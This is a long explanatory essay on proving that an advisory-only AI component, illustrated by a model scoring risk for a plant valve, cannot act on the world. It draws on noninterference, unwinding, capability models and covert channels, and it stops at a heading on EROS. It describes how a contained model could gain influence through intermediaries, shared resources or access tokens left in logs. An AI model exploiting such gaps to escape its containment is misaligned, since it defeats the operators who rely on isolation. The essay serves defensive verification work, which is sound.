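# Verifying that an advisory-only AI component cannot act on the world

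## What it means to say an AI component can only advise

An advisory-only AI component is a program whose designers intend its output to be read as advice, never to operate anything directly. Examples include a monitor that flags odd transactions for a bank clerk and a critic model that grades another model's work. Such a component is supposed to be safer because, if it only advises, somebody else has a chance to look at its mistakes before they affect the world. Whether anyone can prove that a program only advises is a computer security question, and researchers have worked on versions of it since 1973.

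An advisory-only component must not actuate, meaning it must not cause any effect outside the computation, such as moving a valve, sending a payment or changing a live system. The term comes from control engineering. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025) describes the usual loop, in which a controller issues control actions to a process through an actuator, and a sensor returns information about its state. An actuator need not be mechanical. The paper lists deploying an update to a system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives, as a possible actuation.

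In a simple example, a plant has one valve, and only the controller, a small industrial computer, drives it. The controller reads the sensors, takes commands from a human operator and writes logs. An AI model, which is not wired to the valve, reads those logs and writes a risk score to the operator's screen.

Arrangements like this are common. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from six other countries, describes a predictive maintenance system that has read-only access to plant data and produces recommendations. CISA distinguishes such passive systems from active ones, which directly influence control, and urges caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

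The line between advising and acting is less firm than it sounds. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for the people who run a particle detector at CERN. In the pilot, it would only read telemetry, alarm histories and documentation. But the same design has it exchange data with the control system in both directions, act as both a client and a server on the control software's messaging network, and publish a "health" status to the operators' panels. The designers later want to add buttons for pre-approved commands, which the assistant would propose and an operator would confirm. The pilot is intended to be advisory-only, but whether the design ensures this depends on what every other program on the network does with the messages the assistant publishes.

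### Three claims about the valve

Someone who insists that the plant's model can only advise might have any of three claims in mind, each stronger than the one above it:

- **The authority claim:** the model holds no authority over the valve.
- **The controller claim:** nothing the model does changes what the controller does.
- **The valve claim:** nothing the model does changes what happens to the valve, even through the operator.

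Authority here means everything a program can bring about, directly or through others. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) distinguishes it from permission, which covers only the actions a program may perform on objects it can reach directly. If Bob may not open a file, but Alice may and she sends him copies, then Bob has authority to read the file without permission. A program in the plant could easily be a similar intermediary for the model. Suppose the model stores its scores in a table, and a scheduling program installed years earlier reads the table and sends the controller a command to cut the flow whenever a score passes 90. The model then has considerable authority over the valve but no permission on it, so an audit of access rights would find nothing wrong. *Authority Analysis for Least Privilege Environments* (Murray and Lowe, 2007) criticizes conventional analyses in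 general for detecting the permissions a program can acquire but missing the effects it can cause.

The right evidence for the authority claim is therefore a map of which programs can send messages to which. If no chain of permitted messages leads from the model to the controller, the model has no authority over the valve, however it behaves. If a chain does exist, the map shows only that the model might have authority, and somebody has to examine the programs along the chain (to show, for example, that the scheduler ignores the scores). This evidence takes fairly little work to gather and can be quite rigorous, but the map covers only messages that the system's rules provide for. Miller and Shapiro expressly set aside covert channels, which pass information through something not meant for communication.

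The controller claim needs more careful wording than it usually gets, because the model's score can change the controller's behavior by influencing the operator's commands. To describe the software, the claim has to hold those commands fixed: given the same sensor readings and the same operator commands at the same moments, the controller sends the valve the same signals at the same moments, whatever the model does. This is a case of noninterference, the property that what one party sees is the same whatever another party does.

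A model with no authority to act can still interfere with a controller. If the two share a computer, a heavy calculation by the model may delay the controller. If they share a network, the model's data collection may leave too little bandwidth for sensor readings. CISA gives a fictional example in which an AI system only reads data and predicts maintenance for an industrial generator, yet one of the safety and security requirements limits data collection to 80% of network bandwidth.

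Aviation engineers have thought about this for longer than most, because flight functions of very different importance now share processors. In *Partitioning and Protection*, Rushby identifies shared resources as the channels for interaction, and says that ideally each function should behave as if it had its own processor and dedicated lines. Rushby also reports two definitions from certification. Component X is strictly protected from Y if no behaviour of Y has any effect on X's operation, and safely protected if no behaviour of Y has any effect on X's safety properties. The controller claim requires strict protection. A plant owner might accept safe protection, which allows a delay of some microseconds as long as the pressure never passes its limit. The weaker property can be harder to establish, because an engineer can show strict protection without knowing anything about valves, whereas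 safe protection requires an argument about how much delay the physical process can tolerate.

Supporting the controller claim requires either physical separation or a proof about the platform, meaning the processor, the network and the kernel (the core of the operating system, which allocates memory and processor time). No map of permissions can support the claim.

Under the valve claim, the operator's actions are no longer fixed. Taken literally, the claim is false of any useful adviser, because a risk score is meant to change what operators do. The usual mathematics also can't establish it. In the model that Miller and Shapiro use, a program affects the external world only by sending a message to an output device, and the theory doesn't explain what happens after that. The operator's screen is an output device, so evidence about what happens beyond it has to come from experiments with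 people, or from limits placed downstream of the operator, such as an interlock that refuses a dangerous valve position whoever requests it. Mermer and colleagues plan a similar safeguard, a command service that checks the detector's state and blocks unsafe commands. An interlock supports only a weaker valve claim, that the advice may move the valve but not to a harmful position.

Testing the advice itself is a separate task. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing industrial advice from language models, evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis behind it. A pass means only that one action record satisfied one versioned plant profile, and it is not an approval to deploy. Such results help assess the quality of the advice but not how much an operator will rely on it.

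### Why the direction matters

Security proofs about isolation usually aim to stop secrets from leaking. They show that what one program observes does not depend on the private data another program holds. The same kind of proof can show that the model cannot influence the plant's controller. The controller takes the role of the observer, though here it is the party that needs protection rather than the adversary. The model's activity takes the role of the secret, including its outputs, its use of memory, and the times when it is busy. If nothing that reaches the controller varies with that activity, the controller's commands cannot vary with it either.

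This reversal is well established. In *Formalization of security*, Barthe (2026) describes both confidentiality, which forbids flows from secret to public, and integrity, which forbids flows from untrusted to trusted, as instances of noninterference. *Security Properties through the Lens of Modal Logic* (2023) makes the same substitution, replacing secret data with untrusted data and public data with trusted data. So methods built for keeping secrets can support the controller claim when the roles are exchanged.

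However, many proofs of "integrity" establish something narrower than Barthe's policy, so the term can mislead a buyer who wants to protect the controller. The seL4 kernel, which has an unusually complete set of proofs, treats integrity, availability and confidentiality as separate properties. Integrity there means that one application cannot modify data without authorisation. In the plant, that keeps the model from overwriting the controller's memory, but it does not guarantee that everything the controller can observe is free of the model's influence. That guarantee requires the confidentiality theorem, with the controller as the observer, and the theorem rests on an extra assumption about side channels. According to seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*, it covers storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels, which pass information through how long something takes. The theorem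 therefore supports the claim that the controller sends the same signals, but not that it sends them at the same moments.

The two directions differ in some respects. A spy has to decode a leak to use it, while a late controller is a problem even if the delay encodes nothing. Adding random noise to a clock slows the spy but makes the controller less predictable. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, also find a formal difference. Contamination, the amount of untrusted information that reaches trusted outputs, is the dual of a confidentiality leak. Suppression, the amount of information lost from outputs, has no dual. A model could cause suppression by crowding the controller's alarm off the operator's screen, without changing the controller's own behaviour.

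### What a proof of isolation rests on

Any such proof begins from a threat model, a statement of what the adversary can do and observe. *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects* (Murray and van Oorschot, 2018) lists three things that "secure" might mean: that a system withstands the attacks people actually carry out over some period, all possible attacks, or all attacks feasible for an adversary with specified powers. Proofs establish the third, but Murray and van Oorschot suggest that non-experts tend to understand "secure" as the second.

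For the plant, the threat model might be a faulty AI model, or a sound one reading logs that an intruder has altered. The most demanding assumption is that the AI model's process will execute any instructions the platform permits, in whatever order does the most damage. This makes the proof easier in one important respect, because it no longer depends on what the model computes, and nobody has to understand the model's weights. That is the main reason to hope for proofs that a neural network is isolated, when proofs about its behaviour are so much harder to obtain.

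The argument does depend on everything that enforces the isolation working correctly. NIST's entry for *trusted computing base (TCB)* defines this set as all the protection mechanisms, in hardware, firmware and software, that together enforce a security policy. "Trusted" means relied upon, whether or not the reliance is wise. The aim is to keep the set small and the AI model outside it. For seL4 on ARM processors, the set still includes about 340 lines of assembly code, about 1,200 lines of boot code that run before the proof begins to apply, and the hardware. It also includes any device that can write to memory without going through the processor. If the plant's computer has such a network card, the card could in principle overwrite the controller's data without involving the kernel, so the card and its driver are also part of the trusted computing base.

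A machine-checked proof is a logical argument that people usually write and a computer program checks, confirming that each step follows from the rules of logic. The seL4 project mostly uses Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant designed so that the correctness of a proof depends on as little of the assistant's own code as possible. If such a proof misleads anyone, an error in its reasoning is the least likely cause.

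The more likely way is a gap between the machine and its description. Murray and van Oorschot stress that a proof applies to a formal model of the system, a mathematical description of how it behaves, and never to the deployed system itself. Their example is the row-hammer attack, which changes memory cells without writing to them. A typical formal model assumes that a cell changes only when something writes to it. The proof is still a valid deduction about the formal model despite the attack, but the theorem no longer describes the computer on the plant floor. Murray and van Oorschot quote an earlier remark that a formal guarantee is valuable because it "concentrates [remaining] doubt on the assumptions", and this seems the right way to read one. Reading one also takes effort. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week's work to understand seL4's main correctness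 theorem well enough to lecture on it.

### Testing an isolation claim and proving it

An engineer could test the controller claim by recording a day's sensor readings and operator commands, then replaying them to the controller twice, once with the AI model running and once with a dummy in its place, and comparing the signals to the valve. Any difference attributable to the model refutes the claim. Finding no difference shows only that the model's actions in that run had no visible effect. It does not prove the claim, which covers everything the model could do.

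Running more tests adds only limited assurance. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs to find failures, gives assurance only if the deployed software never enters a state the fuzzing did not visit. Murray and van Oorschot judge the probability that this holds for any non-trivial program to be vanishingly small. The assurance is even weaker against a hostile component, because an adversary will look for an unvisited state.

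A proof covers every state of the formal model, even those nobody thought to try, while testing examines the real machine, including hardware faults such as row-hammer. The seL4 project uses both. It tests the machine interfaces that the proofs take as assumptions, the configurations that no proof covers, and whether the specification describes what the developers wanted, which no proof against that specification could reveal.

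The project reports no functional correctness defects in verified code in more than 15 years of testing and deployment since the 2009 proof. In the same period it found small defects in every class of unverified code that the verified configurations rely on, including boot code and assumptions about hardware. The project also cites a study of compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. Researchers spent about six years of processor time searching for wrong translations by CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, and found none in the version under development in early 2011. They found such bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested. Two well-studied programs are a small sample, but the defects were outside what the proofs covered. In the plant, a tester's time is better spent on the network card and the boot sequence than on the proved parts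 of the kernel.

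## 1973 to 2004: The confinement problem and the definition of noninterference

Proving isolation requires an exact definition of it, which researchers took decades to work out, starting from a commercial concern. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who gives confidential data to a program owned by someone else, which he called the service. Operating systems could already stop the service from reading files the customer had not offered, but it was harder to stop it from passing data it had properly received to the program's owner. Lampson noted that a leak generally leaves no sign, whereas a service that does bad work leaves the customer with wrong answers as evidence.

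The confinement problem is how to run an arbitrary program so that it cannot leak information. The system imposes confinement while the program runs, and may trap the program when it tries to escape. The program need not work properly under confinement.

Lampson listed possible leaks, from the obvious (the service writes a file in its owner's directory) to the obscure (its load on the machine slows other programs), and sorted the channels into three types:

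- **Storage channels** use state that the supervisor, an older name for the kernel, keeps for programs. Files count, and so do the locks that stop two programs from using a file at once.
- **Legitimate channels** are outputs that the service has to produce, such as its bill.
- **Covert channels** are "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the service's effect on system load. Most later writers count storage channels as covert too.

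No access rule can remove the bill, because the service's owner must get a copy, and the service can encode something about the customer's data in it. Lampson thought that suitably restricting the bill's format would cut the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take more far-reaching measures. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 messages. An AI model's advice is a legitimate channel in the same sense. A risk score from 0 to 100 carries nearly seven bits, and telling someone to open or close a valve takes one.

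Lampson's simplest rule is total isolation, under which a confined program keeps no memory between calls and calls no other program. This would stop the leaks, but it is impractical because every program depends on the supervisor for input, output and processor time, and those services can leak as well. Lampson therefore let a confined program call others, as long as each was either trusted or also confined.

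He also proposed masking, in which the customer determines everything the service puts into its legitimate and covert channels. For the bill, the customer calculates the amount from the vendor's published specifications, and the service may reject the job. For system load, the supervisor has to enforce the customer's choice, perhaps by slowing the service down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. In the plant, masking would mean that someone other than the AI model sets when it runs and how much network traffic it generates.

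### Living with some leakage

Enforcement can take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggested limiting the capacity of covert channels instead when customers could tolerate some leakage. The US government took this approach in the Orange Book, the Department of Defense's (1985) criteria for evaluating the security of computer systems. Under its guideline on covert channels, designers should weigh leakage against performance, because pushing the channels' bandwidth below a certain rate often slows the system for legitimate users. The government thus officially accepted some leakage even from systems holding classified data. These systems should have no high-bandwidth channels, defined as those faster than 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in under three seconds.

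A limit in bits per second is useful to an owner who fears bulk theft, since copying a ten-megabyte database at one bit per second takes more than two years. It is much less useful to the owner of the plant, because a single bit of influence at the wrong moment can still decide whether the controller closes the valve on time.

A deeper difficulty with Lampson's approach was that blocking every channel required first listing them all. He doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to do this for any system of even moderate complexity. His examples covered the full range of leaks he had been able to think of.

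### Deleting one party's commands

In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Goguen and Meseguer asked what must be true of the receiving party if no information reaches it, instead of listing the routes by which information might travel.

They describe a system as a state machine. It has users, who may be people or programs, and commands that users issue. One function gives the next state after a command, and another gives the output that each user sees in a given state. A history, *w*, is any finite sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who issued it, starting from a fixed initial state. Write out_C(*w*) for what user C sees after history *w*, and purge_M(*w*) for the same history with all of user M's commands deleted. Then M does not interfere with C if, for every history *w*,

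out_C(*w*) = out_C(purge_M(*w*)).

If M is the AI model and C the plant's controller, the equation means that the controller always sees what it would have seen had the model done nothing. Because the history may be any sequence of commands, this covers a hostile model too. McLean's related conclusion in *Security Models and Information Flow* is that definitions of this kind must count programs among the system's explicit inputs to treat causes properly.

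A small machine illustrates the definition. The model and the controller store data on one disk with four blocks, and nothing frees a block once it is written. The model has one command, *log*, which writes a block of notes. The controller has one command, *save*, which writes a block of sensor readings and puts "ok" or "disk full" on the controller's display. In the reserved version of the machine, each party owns two blocks, and *log* does nothing once the model's two are full. In the shared version, either party may take any free block.

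| History | Controller sees, reserved version | Controller sees, shared version |
|---|---|---|
| log, log, log, log, save | ok | disk full |
| save (the model's commands deleted) | ok | ok |

In the reserved version the two rows agree, and they would for any other history, because *log* never changes anything that *save* depends on. In the shared version, the model's four commands fill the disk, and deleting them from the history changes the controller's output. This one history is enough to show that noninterference fails, although the model has neither read nor overwritten any of the controller's data. Testing could easily miss the fault, since every history of four commands or fewer passes. The drawback of the reserved version is that the controller gets "disk full" on its third *save* even if the model's half of the disk is empty.

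Goguen and Meseguer define a policy as a set of noninterference claims, which may be conditional. For instance, a policy can require that a user's command has no effect on anyone unless the user currently holds the right to issue it. The plant's owner could use a conditional claim to require that the model's valve commands do nothing until an operator grants it the right to use them.

The definition is only as complete as the description of the machine. Goguen and Meseguer assume that the output function records everything the system tells a user, and they do not try to describe what users learn in other ways. The disk machine has no clock. If a burst of *log* commands delayed the reply to *save* by a tenth of a second, the reserved version would still satisfy the equation, because the output contains only the words on the display. Lampson's problem of listing every channel therefore remains,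 because the description must include everything a user can observe. Goguen and Meseguer acknowledge this kind of limit. They divide the work into four stages (finding out what a community needs, stating it formally, describing the system, and proving that the description meets the requirement) and call only the last purely mathematical.

### Checking one step at a time

There are infinitely many histories, so nobody can check the equation case by case. Goguen and Meseguer (1984) introduced a technique called unwinding in *Unwinding and Inference Control*. They gave a simple necessary and sufficient condition for multilevel security, the military policy that lets information flow only towards higher classifications.

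The version that later proofs build on comes from Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*. The person doing the proof first chooses, for each party, a relation that says which states look alike to that party. Three conditions on single steps then suffice. For the controller they are:

- **Output consistency:** in two states that look alike to the controller, it gets the same output.
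- **Step consistency:** if two states look alike to the controller, they still look alike after the same command in each.
- **Local respect:** a command from a party that must not interfere leaves the state looking the same to the controller as before.

The proof that these conditions are enough compares two copies of the machine that start in the same state. One runs the full history, and the other runs the history without the model's commands. When the first copy runs one of the model's commands, the second stays as it is, and by local respect the controller's view does not change. When both run one of the controller's commands, step consistency keeps them looking alike to the controller. At the end, output consistency gives the controller the same output from both.

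For the reserved disk, suppose that two states look alike to the controller when it has used the same number of its own blocks and its display reads the same. All three conditions then clearly hold. With the shared disk, that choice fails step consistency, because an empty disk and one that the model has filled look alike, yet *save* succeeds on the first and fails on the second. Adding the number of free blocks to the controller's view repairs step consistency but breaks local respect, because every successful *log* now changes the view. No other choice can work, because the three conditions together would imply an equation that is false for the shared disk.

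Rushby also proved the converse, that a suitable relation exists for every system that satisfies the definition. If an engineer's proof fails, therefore, the engineer has either chosen the wrong relation or found a real leak. The engineer has to find a suitable relation, but can then check each of a kernel's operations separately, without reasoning about whole histories.

### Influence that must pass through somebody else

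Complete isolation suits few real systems. Rushby had earlier proposed the separation kernel, which keeps programs on one computer apart and lets them communicate only through specified channels. His first method for verifying such a kernel was to remove the mechanisms that provide those channels and then prove that the remaining parts were isolated. By 1992 he accepted that another researcher had shown a subtle flaw in how this method treated channels, although the technique for proving complete separation had survived close scrutiny with small corrections.

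The plant needs a channel policy, under which the AI model may influence the controller only through the operator. Plain noninterference cannot express this. If the model must not interfere with the controller, deleting the model's commands must change nothing for the controller, which rules out even a warning that the operator reads and acts on. If the model may interfere, the policy permits a direct connection. Rushby found only one sensible reading of a channel policy under the plain definition, in which the operator consists of two halves that never communicate.

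Haigh and Young had solved this in the 1980s by deleting fewer commands. Suppose the model posts a score of 95, the operator orders a cut in the flow, the model posts a score of 20, and the controller acts. The 95 stays in the history because the operator did something after it, but the 20 is deleted, and the controller must behave the same without it. In general, intransitive noninterference keeps a command if a chain of later commands connects the party that issued it to the observer and the policy permits each link.

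The unwinding theorem needs only one change: step consistency now applies only to pairs of states that look alike both to the observer and to the party issuing the command. Rushby had a computer check the proof, a sensible precaution because Goguen and Meseguer's original treatment of such policies was incorrect and, he argued, so was Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem.

Intransitive noninterference requires very little of the intermediary. Rushby gives an example in which two parties each set a register, a third has a single command that stores the sum of the two in another register, and a fourth reads the sum. The system satisfies its policy because nothing reaches the fourth party until the third has acted. Suppose the third party is the plant's operator and the single command is the key that dismisses an alert. A console that forwards the model's queued order to the controller whenever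 the operator dismisses an alert satisfies the policy in the same way, even though the operator has made no decision about the order.

Rushby treated the intermediary's own behaviour as a separate problem. Roscoe and Goldsmith later criticised the definition with examples of badly built intermediaries. Von Oheimb replied in *Information Flow Control Revisited* (2004) that the fault lay at least partly in how those intermediaries were built. The dispute changes little for a plant owner. A proof of this kind shows that every path from the model to the controller goes through the operator's console, but the console's software still has to be checked separately.

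### Hiding data without hiding activity

Goguen and Meseguer's purge definition protects information about whether a party has acted, by comparing two histories from the same starting state. System owners often care more about protecting the data a party holds, so von Oheimb introduced nonleakage, which compares the same history run from two starting states. If the two states look alike to every party whose information may reach the observer during that history, the observer must get the same output at the end.

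The shared disk, which failed noninterference, satisfies nonleakage if the specification lets the controller see the number of free blocks. Two disks with equal free space then behave identically for the controller, even if the model's notes on them differ. The notes stay private, but the model can still fill the disk. Anyone relying on a theorem of this form, such as seL4's, has to read it together with its definition of which states each component cannot tell apart.

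Von Oheimb also combined noninterference and nonleakage in a property called noninfluence, which compares runs from two states that look alike, with commands deleted from one run. Noninfluence is stronger than noninterference but follows from the same unwinding conditions. Nonleakage alone does not require local respect, one of those conditions.

Von Oheimb applied nonleakage to a smart-card processor, the Infineon SLE66. An earlier analysis had counted a secret as leaked only if its exact representation appeared on the chip's external interface, but the new one also covered partial leaks. The description of the chip left its functions largely unspecified, so he had to take it as an axiom that they do not give secrets away. The proof also turned up a leak that the designers already knew about and permitted. A spy may obtain either one encrypted secret or the encryption key, after which the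 chip locks itself so that nobody gets both. A spy can also learn which of the chip's secret functions are available. Apart from these exceptions, no secret information leaks, even in part, provided the axiom holds.

### Why no single run can show it

An auditor can check many security rules against the record of one run. If the rule is that every operation must match the requester's access rights, a single forbidden operation proves a breach. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains that noninterference can't be checked this way, because it also depends on what the machine does in other runs. Take the run in which the model logs four times and the controller then sees "disk full". The record doesn't show whether the logging caused the message. A machine whose disk was full from the start could produce the same record, but its controller would have seen "disk full" even if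 the model had logged nothing.

Clarkson and Schneider call the record of a run a trace. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable traces, and a system has the property if all its traces are in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, each represented as a set of traces. Goguen and Meseguer's policy becomes the set of deterministic systems in which every trace has a counterpart with none of the untrusted party's inputs and the same events for the observer. A limit on average response time across all runs is also a hyperproperty, since a slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

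For the plant, this means that engineers cannot establish from a log of a single day's operation, however complete, that the AI model did not influence the controller. The replay test, which compares a run with the model and a run without it, is the smallest experiment that can provide evidence on this question. Provers use a similar technique called self-composition, which combines copies of the system into one larger system so that a claim about several runs of the original becomes an ordinary claim about one run of the combination. Schneider, in *Verifying Hyperproperties with Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA)*, describes extending this to more kinds of hyperproperty with tools that engineers already use to check industrial designs.

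Hyperproperties also explain a hidden risk in the usual way of building verified software. Developers start with an abstract specification that leaves some choices open, then write more concrete versions that settle them. Each version is a refinement of the last, meaning it can do only what the earlier version allowed. Refinement preserves ordinary properties, because removing traces cannot add a bad one.

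Refining a system can break noninterference. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing to determine which. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so the system meets the policy that its possible outputs must not depend on the secret. A version that always outputs the secret is a refinement of this system, but it violates the policy. Peter Ryan's tutorial *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* describes it as well known that step-by-step development preserves ordinary safety properties but tends not to preserve security properties.

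The same thing could happen in the plant without anyone intending it. Suppose the network's specification allows the network to deliver either the model's message or the controller's first. A programmer then implements it with a rule that favours whichever party has sent less recently. The rule is sensible and meets the specification, but it makes the order in which the controller's messages arrive depend on what the model has been doing.

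One remedy is to require the specification to meet a stronger condition, observational determinism, under which any two runs that start out looking alike to the observer must continue to look alike. Because the condition applies to every pair of runs, removing some runs cannot violate it. Clarkson and Schneider showed that refinement preserves every policy in a class they call safety hyperproperties. However, the specification must then settle in advance any choice whose result the controller could see, such as which message goes first.

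### What eleven proofs leave out

In *Noninterference specifications for secure systems* (2020), Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared what developers had proved about eleven verified systems. They found four kinds of specification, often with small variations between systems.

| Kind of specification | Systems | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Noninterference, by deleting commands | PROSPER, Reflex, Block Access Controller, NiStar | In PROSPER, partitions that communicate with each other |
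| Nonleakage | seL4, Ironclad | The fact that another party has acted; in Ironclad, the component that deliberately releases data |
| Output and step consistency | CertiKOS, SFSCQ, Komodo | In CertiKOS, flows from a process to a child it creates; in SFSCQ, the existence and length of other users' files |
| Output consistency, weakened step consistency and local respect | New versions of CertiKOS and Komodo | Whatever an authorised intermediary chooses to pass on |

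The gap in Komodo matters most for an advisory component. Komodo protects enclaves, areas of memory that an untrusted operating system manages but must not read or influence. Its proof of "enclave integrity" amounts to step consistency, which means that two states that look alike to the enclave still look alike after each action. The proof rules out overwriting the enclave's memory with data hidden from the enclave, because two such states could then differ. But as Nelson and colleagues point out, the specification does not forbid the operating system from overwriting that memory with zeros. Both states would then contain the same zeros and still look alike.

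In the plant, a theorem of the same form could hold even if the AI model reset the controller's pressure limit to zero. Local respect rules this out, because it requires the controller's view to be the same before and after the model's step. A buyer who wants to protect a controller should ask whether the proof includes local respect or something that implies it.

Deliberate sharing causes another problem. In the SFSCQ file system, suppose two states differ only in the contents of one of Alice's files, which Bob cannot read. The states look the same to Bob until Alice makes him the file's owner, after which he can tell them apart. This legitimate operation violates step consistency, so the developers added a special precondition for it. Ironclad's developers instead kept the component that releases data outside the noninterference theorem and proved separately that it works correctly. Other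 systems, including NiStar and seL4, use an intransitive policy that specifies the permitted releases. Nelson and colleagues find that such policies make releases explicit but are hard to devise and less intuitive to read, while each exception like SFSCQ's needs its own audit.

All eleven systems are single-threaded, and Nelson and colleagues say that extending noninterference to concurrent systems is challenging. If the plant's owner put the AI model and the controller on different cores of one processor, the two would run at the same time, and none of the eleven theorems would apply.

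## 1976 to 2006: Proving what a program can reach when references are its only power

The plant's owner can make progress without proving noninterference. The authority claim needs only a map of which programs can send messages to which. Some operating systems and programming languages make that map easier to check, because they let a program affect only the things it holds references to.

The idea goes back to 1966, when Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term "capability". According to Shapiro's *Thinking About Capabilities* (2004), they defined a capability as the name of an object paired with a set of rights to use it. The supervisor keeps each program's capabilities in a protected list. The program can use the entries but cannot write them, so it cannot forge a capability.

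Most systems work differently, as Miller and Shapiro illustrate with two Unix commands that copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user passes two names and `cp` opens the files itself, so it needs all of the user's authority over files because the user might name any of them. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's command shell opens both files and passes the open connections to `cat`, which needs no other authority. `cp` relies on ambient authority, which a program has because of who runs it, without holding a specific reference. In a capability system, programs have no ambient authority and can use only the references they hold, as `cat` does here.

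### Four ways to get a reference

Miller, in *Robust Composition*, his doctoral thesis of 2006, sets out the rules of the object-capability model. Programs, files and devices are all objects, and an object can affect another only by sending a message along a reference. The AI model could come to hold a reference to some object in only four ways:

- **Initial conditions:** it already holds the reference when the analysis begins.
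- **Parenthood:** it created the object.
- **Endowment:** whoever created the model held the reference and built it in.
- **Introduction:** a program that can reach both the model and the object sends the model a message containing the reference.

Nobody can create a link between two groups of objects that have no link already. Miller's phrase for this is "only connectivity begets connectivity".

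Here is the plant as a reference graph, with a box where the model leaves its scores:

| Object | References it holds |
|---|---|
| AI model | log (read), score box (write) |
| Operator's console | score box (read), controller (send commands) |
| Controller | sensors (read), log (write), valve (set) |

Only the controller has a reference to the valve. The controller has no reference to the model, but it writes to a log that the model reads, so the model could get the valve reference only through the log. This cannot happen if the log can store only text and numbers, whatever the programs do. If the log can also store references, a bug in the controller could put the valve reference there for the model to pick up.

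The model could also influence the valve without holding a reference to it. It writes a score, and if the console's software is written to act on that score, the console commands the controller to set the valve. If the owner removes the console's reference to the controller and has operators type commands at a separate terminal, the only remaining path runs through the operators, whom the graph does not include.

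If the graph has no path from the model to the valve, no sequence of permitted messages, however long, can connect them, even if every program in the graph is hostile. But the graph must include everyone who can change it. A technician's command shell may hold references to every object in the plant, and a hostile shell could connect any object to any other. The owner therefore has to trust the shell, or at least the person using it.

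### Two results of 1976

Programs can pass rights to one another, so a graph of who holds which rights now doesn't show who could acquire them later. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman asked whether an algorithm could determine if a given program can ever acquire a given right. They called this the safety problem. Their model is a table with a row for each program or user, a column for each object, and a list of rights in each cell. The system's designer chooses a set of commands, each of which adds or removes rights, rows or columns only if certain rights are present.

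Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm solves the safety problem for every set of commands. The proof uses the table to simulate an arbitrary computer. Each row stands for one position on the computer's memory tape, and the rights in the table record which symbol is there, which position comes next, and where the computer is working. Each command performs one step, and a particular right appears only if the computer halts. An algorithm for the safety problem would therefore determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing had shown was impossible in 1936.

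The safety problem is decidable in restricted cases, such as when each command makes only one change to the table. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later corrected an error in the proof of how hard this case is. The original proof had wrongly treated such systems as if rights only accumulated.

People often take the main result to mean that nobody can ever predict where rights will spread. Miller objects that it shows only how easily a designer can choose rules that make prediction impossible. In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder described a system whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size, as O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, recounts. This is the take-grant model, whose rules are fixed:

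- **Take:** a program with the take right over another may copy any right the other holds.
- **Grant:** a program with the grant right over another may give it any right it holds itself.
- **Create and remove:** a program may create a new object with any rights over it, and may give up rights it has.

In the simplest version, where every object is an active program, a right can spread to a program exactly when a chain of take and grant links connects it to a holder of the right. The direction of the links doesn't matter. Suppose a maintenance tool has the right to set the valve and the take right over the AI model, while the model has no rights over the tool. The model creates a new object and holds take and grant rights over it. The tool takes the grant right over that object from the model and uses it to give the object the valve right, which the model then takes.

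This requires the tool to cooperate, so the theorem describes what could happen if both programs were hostile. That is the right assumption for an owner who has not examined either program. An algorithm can also find the chains quickly, since it only has to follow the links. An owner choosing a platform should therefore look at its rules for passing on rights before considering how many programs it will run.

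### Boebert's objection

In 1984, Earl Boebert argued that a capability machine without extra checks could not enforce military secrecy rules. These rules let a program read only at or below its own secrecy level and write only at or above it. The write rule, called the *-property ("star property"), stops secrets from leaking to lower levels.

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) goes through Boebert's argument step by step. Alice works at the low level and Bob at the high level, and each level has a segment of memory. Alice may read and write the low segment, and Bob may read it. Alice stores her write capability for the low segment in that segment. Bob reads the capability, which the policy should have denied him, and can now use it to copy secrets into the low segment.

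The plant has the same structure, with the controller as Alice and the AI model as Bob. Information is supposed to flow from the controller to the model through the log, and never back. If the log can carry references, the controller can accidentally give the model a way to send commands back.

Miller and colleagues reply that Boebert's argument assumes a program can send a capability wherever it can send data. In most capability systems, the kernel or the language keeps the two apart and has a separate right for transferring each. The owner then lets data, but not capabilities, cross between levels. Bob can still read the low segment, but he can't get the capability to write to it.

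In a mailing-list thread named after the paper, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering objections with extensions to the capability model. Its reply to Boebert seems fair, though, because the repaired system satisfies Boebert's own definition of an unmodified capability machine, and working systems such as KeyKOS already kept capabilities and data apart. Paul Karger's 1988 thesis described a "fundamental inability" of capability systems to solve the confinement problem, but acknowledged a few pages later that KeyKOS had solved it.

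Boebert's objection still holds for systems in which a capability is a secret number, because anyone who can send data can send the number. Amoeba, a distributed operating system, worked this way, and so do the access tokens that many web services use today. Miller argues that nothing can prevent Boebert's attack between machines that do not trust each other and communicate over an open network, because they exchange only data. If the plant's controller writes an access token to its log, an AI model that reads the log can acquire the token's authority, and a reference graph of the local machine will not show that the model has it.

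### What Shapiro and Weber proved about EROS

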